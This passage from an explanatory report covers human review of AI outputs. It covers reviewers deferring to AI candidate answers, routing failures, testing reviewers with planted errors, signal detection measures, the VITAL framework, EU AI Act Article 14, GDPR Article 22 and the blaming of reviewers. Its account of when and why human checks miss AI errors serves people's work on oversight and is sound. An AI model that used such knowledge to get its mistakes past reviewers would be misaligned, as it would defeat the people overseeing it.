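| Correct answers per 1,000 items | Where Sonnet was right (653) | Where Sonnet was wrong (347) | Total |
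|---|---|---|---|
| Committees without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committees with three candidate answers | 545 | 72 | 617 |

With assistance, the committees' catch rate on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This reduced the share of all cases where the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an ideal router would reach only about 72% accuracy with the assisted committees. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no change, although its reviewers had become much less useful as a check on the AI.

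Giving raters a list of candidate answers often failed to help, even when the list contained the right one. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, an AI trading agent had told its manager about an insider tip, so its report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters saw this. All three raters who received candidate answers deferred to them and called the report deceptive, though two were only 50% confident and the third 25%.

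The other form of assistance used Google's Gemini to divide each item into smaller questions, and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to people. But on the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people to them randomly, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the factual questions, the assistants also lacked web search, although the comparison models had it. This may explain part of the 26-point drop in accuracy among raters with three candidates on those questions. But accuracy on the AI's errors fell by similar amounts with both forms of assistance.

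Routing captured almost none of the possible gain. Each of the 260 set-ups mentioned earlier combined a dataset, a confidence measure and a pairing of people with a model. Even when the researchers chose the best routing rule for each set-up after seeing the results, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. One rule always chose Gemini's answer over the unaided committees' and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

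The worst failures were on questions about safety and deception, where two different kinds of router both missed about 59% of the available corrections. One relied on whether the model gave the same answer several times. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time, so the router kept it.

### Why evidence and answers can have opposite effects

An AI model's wrong answers usually look much like its right ones, so seeing an answer does little to help the reviewer judge whether it is right. It mainly makes them less willing to object, which lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The reviewer's overall accuracy may still rise if the AI is usually right. In the signal detection model described at the start, evidence that would look different if the AI were wrong increases precision, so the catch rate can rise while the false alarm rate falls.

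The results with candidate answers fit this account. When Sonnet was correct, the committees' error rate fell from about 24% to 17%, but they also corrected fewer of its mistakes. The court assistant led to more catches and fewer false alarms, as expected from showing evidence. But it showed recommendations as well as quotes, so we can't tell from the trial whether the quotes made the difference. Jain and colleagues tested this more directly in a fact-checking study described by Shi and colleagues. Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict, but not when they saw only its search results and evidence.

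Explanations often resemble evidence without working like it. In the dermatology study, laypeople's accuracy changed as follows when they saw the AI's suggestion:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations mentioned features such as an irregular border, which laypeople couldn't easily assess. They made both right and wrong suggestions more persuasive. Because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images, overall accuracy still rose more with explanations (7.7 points) than without (4.8). If the AI had been right only half the time, the same effects would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points with explanations and 3 without.

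Physicians hardly lost any accuracy when the AI was wrong, but this is weak evidence that they noticed its errors, because they were right 11.5% of the time without AI and had very little accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues think the physicians' expertise protected them, which may be right, since medical students deferred more to the AI on the same task.

In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong AI suggestions led people into wrong decisions whether the suggestions came as a bare label, with written reasons or with highlighted text. Pointing to a passage is therefore not enough to prevent errors when the AI also gives a wrong verdict. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* could search the whole internet for evidence, yet they became more confident in wrong answers because they already had an answer in mind when they began.

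Evidence seems to help when the reviewer can check it quickly and when it could contradict the AI. A quoted payment date meets both conditions because the reviewer can open the page and compare the date with the legal limit. Even accurate quotes can mislead if the assistant leaves out the page that contradicts them. At the bank, software could show the income stated in the refusal letter beside the payslip and bank statements, without indicating whether the refusal is right. An officer who has to find the mismatch is less likely to accept the AI's conclusion by default, though no study has tested this for loan letters.

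### Workload, time and loss of skill

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

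The law students, with up to 10 minutes per case, did much better even without AI. They rejected eight of 11 cases with defects that serious, though they also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect. The difference in time is an obvious explanation, but the groups also differed in other ways. The students worked through an explicit checklist, which the court does not use as standard, and knew they were in a study, while the court's attorneys had far more experience.

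More time does not help if reviewers have no good way to use it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, assistance often made people take much longer without making them more accurate. The second wave of freelancers in *Confirmation bias* could spend more than 20 minutes on a question and earned money for correct answers, but few took the extra time. A bank that wants its officers to catch more errors would therefore have to give them enough time and something to check against.

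None of these experiments measured loss of skill, because each compared people over a short period. The closest evidence is a difference in skill between people in the dermatology study. Laypeople who counted as deferential had been right on 65.8% of images before seeing the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. If weaker reviewers defer more, reviewers whose skills decline might too. But some of the gap in accuracy follows from the definition of deferential, since people who are worse at judging moles are more likely to get every one of the AI's errors wrong, whether or not they defer.

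To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same reviewers without AI before they start using it and again months later, along with a comparison group that never uses it. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could show whether staff come to rely on the assistant more over time. The study will reveal a loss of skill only if staff also review some cases without the assistant.

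## Testing a human check, and what the law requires of it

The bank can see how many letters its officers reject, but not how many wrong letters they approve. To find out, it can plant errors in some letters and check whether the officers catch them.

### Why approval and override rates prove little

As with approval prompts, an approval rate alone is little evidence of how well a human check works. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, an officer who rejects 50 drafts at random has the same 95% approval rate as one who rejects only the 50 wrong ones.

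The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is no better a measure. When errors are rare, most overrides are false alarms. An officer with a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10% would reject 22 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones, 117 in all. If the catch rate halved, the total would fall only to 106, and the bank would probably not notice.

Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really checking it, although an officer could satisfy such a standard by rejecting letters at random. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites guidance of this kind from European data protection authorities and the UK's regulator.

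Errors found later are better evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a record for each piece of research work their AI systems produce. The record would show whether a person reviewed the work, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped with the review, which defects emerged, how serious they were and how long they took to find. A bank could do the same for its letters, but the record would leave out errors that nobody finds. And if the bank sends its riskiest drafts to officers, reviewed letters may contain more defects than unreviewed ones even when the reviews work well.

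### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known error that the bank puts among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. A test could run like this:

1. The bank lists the errors its model makes in practice, such as a false reason for refusal or a missing appeal deadline.
2. Two officers confirm that a set of drafts is correct. The bank plants one error in some of these drafts and leaves the others unchanged as controls.
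3. Software mixes both kinds into the ordinary queue at a known rate, for example 20 seeded drafts per 1,000, with nothing to mark them out. The reviewers know that the bank runs such tests, but not which drafts belong to them.
4. The bank records whether the officer finds the planted error, whether the officer repairs it, and how often the officer rejects a control. If the officer rejects a seeded draft only because of its greeting, that is not a catch.
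5. Before any letter leaves the bank, software replaces each test draft with its confirmed original. It also keeps the seeds out of the data that developers use for training.

The result of a test can depend on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A bank that plants only false statements would therefore not learn whether its officers notice omissions, such as a missing deadline.

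*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, with errors graded from subtle to blatant. Most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught about half of the numerical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. An average catch rate therefore depends on the mix of seeded errors, so the bank should report the rate for each type and severity.

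Reviewers also need a chance to find the error. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or one with two digits swapped. To check a figure, it had to look up lines in the company's accounts. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A test that gives officers ten minutes per letter would therefore be a poor guide to how many errors they catch when they have only two minutes.

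More seeds give a more precise estimate of an officer's catch rate. If the measured rate is 44%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 seeds and about 7 points with 200. But at 20 seeds per 1,000 drafts, an officer would have to read 10,000 drafts to see 200 seeds.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have used this method for decades. At many checkpoints, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, they see a message that the threat was artificial, and the bag carries on as normal. If they miss the threat, they see a message that they missed it. The software records the result in both cases.

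The artificial threats matter because real ones are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The experiment directly tested how rarity affects misses, which the experiments on AI review did not, but finding a tool in a picture is a different task from finding a false reason in a letter.

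In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets apart from other objects doesn't get worse. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose the bank's model improves until only one draft in 1,000 is wrong. If the bank adds ten seeded drafts to every 1,000, errors become about 11 times as common, and officers may read more carefully. If they do, the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues, so a bank that plants errors for one week a year will probably overestimate the share its officers catch in the other 51.

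### One number for sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their general suspicion, measures sensitivity as d′ ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

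The teaching experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors with 10% false alarms. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28,

**d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13**

On average, wrong ratings therefore looked 1.13 standard deviations more suspicious to these experts than correct ones. Shown one of each side by side, they would have identified the wrong one about 79% of the time. Someone who can't tell wrong ratings from correct ones would flag both at the same rate and have a d′ of 0.

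A reviewer who caught 70% of errors with 27% false alarms would have almost the same d′ as the experts. That reviewer would be more suspicious but no better at telling correct work from errors. The law students who checked debt cases in Los Angeles did get better at this when an AI assistant found the relevant pages for them, with d′ rising from about 1.9 to about 2.5.

The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, which is only roughly true. It also fails if a reviewer catches every seed, because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a catch and one seed to the count, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. d′ doesn't show which balance of misses and false alarms is best, since that depends on how serious each is. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′ for the AI systems in that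 test.

### VITAL: human review as a control that needs testing

Drug companies already have to validate the software they use in clinical trials. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, extend the idea of validation to AI agents and the people who check them. The researchers work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine.

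Under VITAL, a company first rates how risky an agent is without counting on a reviewer to stop its mistakes:

**risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact**

Autonomy runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other three factors start at 1 and rise as actions become harder to undo, harder to explain or more likely to affect patients. An agent that compares designs for a clinical trial scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 30.4, which counts as very high. People must approve the final design, but that doesn't lower the score. The company must treat human review as something "specified as a control and validated as part of the workflow", and can count it only afterwards, when it assesses the remaining risk.

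Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Suppose an agent picks hospitals for a trial by combining several data sources, but the data on each hospital's current capacity get lost. The final ranking may still look plausible. A reviewer who sees only the ranking can reject it but cannot spot the fault. Approval can also come too early, because the agent can still go wrong afterwards.

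The company could test this by removing the capacity data and seeing whether the reviewer notices. VITAL calls for similar tests, with missing data and conflicting evidence, and for companies to set the pass mark beforehand. Its four worked examples show how to classify an agent and plan the tests, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch problems. The risk scores also depend on multipliers that Burugupalli and colleagues chose for illustration. With a milder set, three of the four examples dropped to a lower category.

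Zhu and Cai propose a broader rule, which they call justified delegation. An organisation should expand an AI system's permissions only as far as it has evidence that people and software can detect the system's failures, recover from them and keep control.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or both.

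The article lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It places no direct duty on the overseer. The right-hand column gives tests that a bank could run, but the law does not prescribe them.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Make the AI gradually less accurate in a trial and see who notices |
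| Stay aware of automation bias | Compare officers' decisions with and without a wrong AI suggestion |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask officers what a given score means for a real applicant |
| Ignore, override or reverse an output | Plant errors and count how many officers repair |
| Stop the system safely | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest, because awareness offers limited protection. Faulty advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

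When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, although a false match could do serious harm in those authorities' work.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

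| Type of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, listed in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private bank that installs its model in 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

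One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The missing standards could therefore settle whether "effectively" overseen requires a company to measure its reviewers' performance or only to appoint reviewers.

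### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

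A refused applicant could therefore ask for an officer to review the case. Green points out that this puts the burden on the applicant, who may not know about the right and has already suffered the harm. The word "solely" also gives a bank a reason to add an officer who signs everything.

The European Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, the bureau explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, since the lender could not explain the score and the bureau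 could refuse to. The court left it to a German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", but a test with planted errors could supply evidence. If officers accept 95% of deliberately wrong scores, it is hard to argue that they don't draw strongly on the scores they are given.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green finds that people mostly can't do what these rules require. He also finds that the rules help governments adopt algorithms they shouldn't use at all, because they make it seem that someone is in control.

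*State v. Loomis* illustrates the second fault. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, despite worries about errors and bias, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the same worries that judges' discretion was supposed to settle. If the court did not trust the score, it could have barred its use until someone improved it.

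Green's conclusion on the first fault is too sweeping for the evidence available now. Reviewers often miss at least half of the errors, but the Los Angeles students caught most defects, and Green himself mentions the child-welfare staff who overrode many wrong scores. The second fault doesn't depend on catch rates, because even a perfect reviewer can correct only a system's individual decisions. Green argues that if a city should not be using face recognition to watch its residents, better checking makes the practice harder to challenge.

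Green wants governments to assume that human oversight doesn't work until someone proves otherwise, but not to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test the arrangement first on laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. These requirements would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and oversight that works in a laboratory may still fail in a busy office.

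### Reviewers who take the blame

When a system under human oversight fails, the nearest person is easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to a medical chatbot that recommends drugs that shouldn't be taken together. People blame the nurse for missing the mistake, although the hospital made the nurse responsible for catching it.

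Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after face-recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a tool that almost always identified the wrong person.

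Blame may shift towards people even without evidence that they were at fault. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which about 1,800 participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake. The story did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants gave the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being that employee, probably because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. These were invented stories about teammates, so the results only suggest how a court or an employer would treat a reviewer who missed an error.

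### Tying duties to demonstrated performance

An organisation can avoid much of this unfairness by making reviewers responsible only for errors that tests show they can catch. The bank would plant each type of error in letters that officers check under ordinary working conditions. If most officers catch a missing deadline, the bank can reasonably expect every officer to catch it. If 18 out of 20 miss a false reason for refusal, the fault lies with the screen, the time allowed or the task. The bank then has to change one of these, have software check the reason, or stop using the model for such letters. Managers are responsible for that choice, as Green wants.

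Seeded errors can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so a good test result does not make officers answerable for every fault. Managers could also misuse the tests to punish individual officers for a few misses, which may be bad luck when each officer is tested on 20 seeded errors.

Testing officers one at a time may also miss part of how a workplace catches errors. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by decisions. A confident AI answer may discourage an officer from asking a colleague. No experiment supports this argument, but the bank can allow for it by letting officers consult each other during the test as they normally would. It can also record whether anyone reports a repeated error to the developers.
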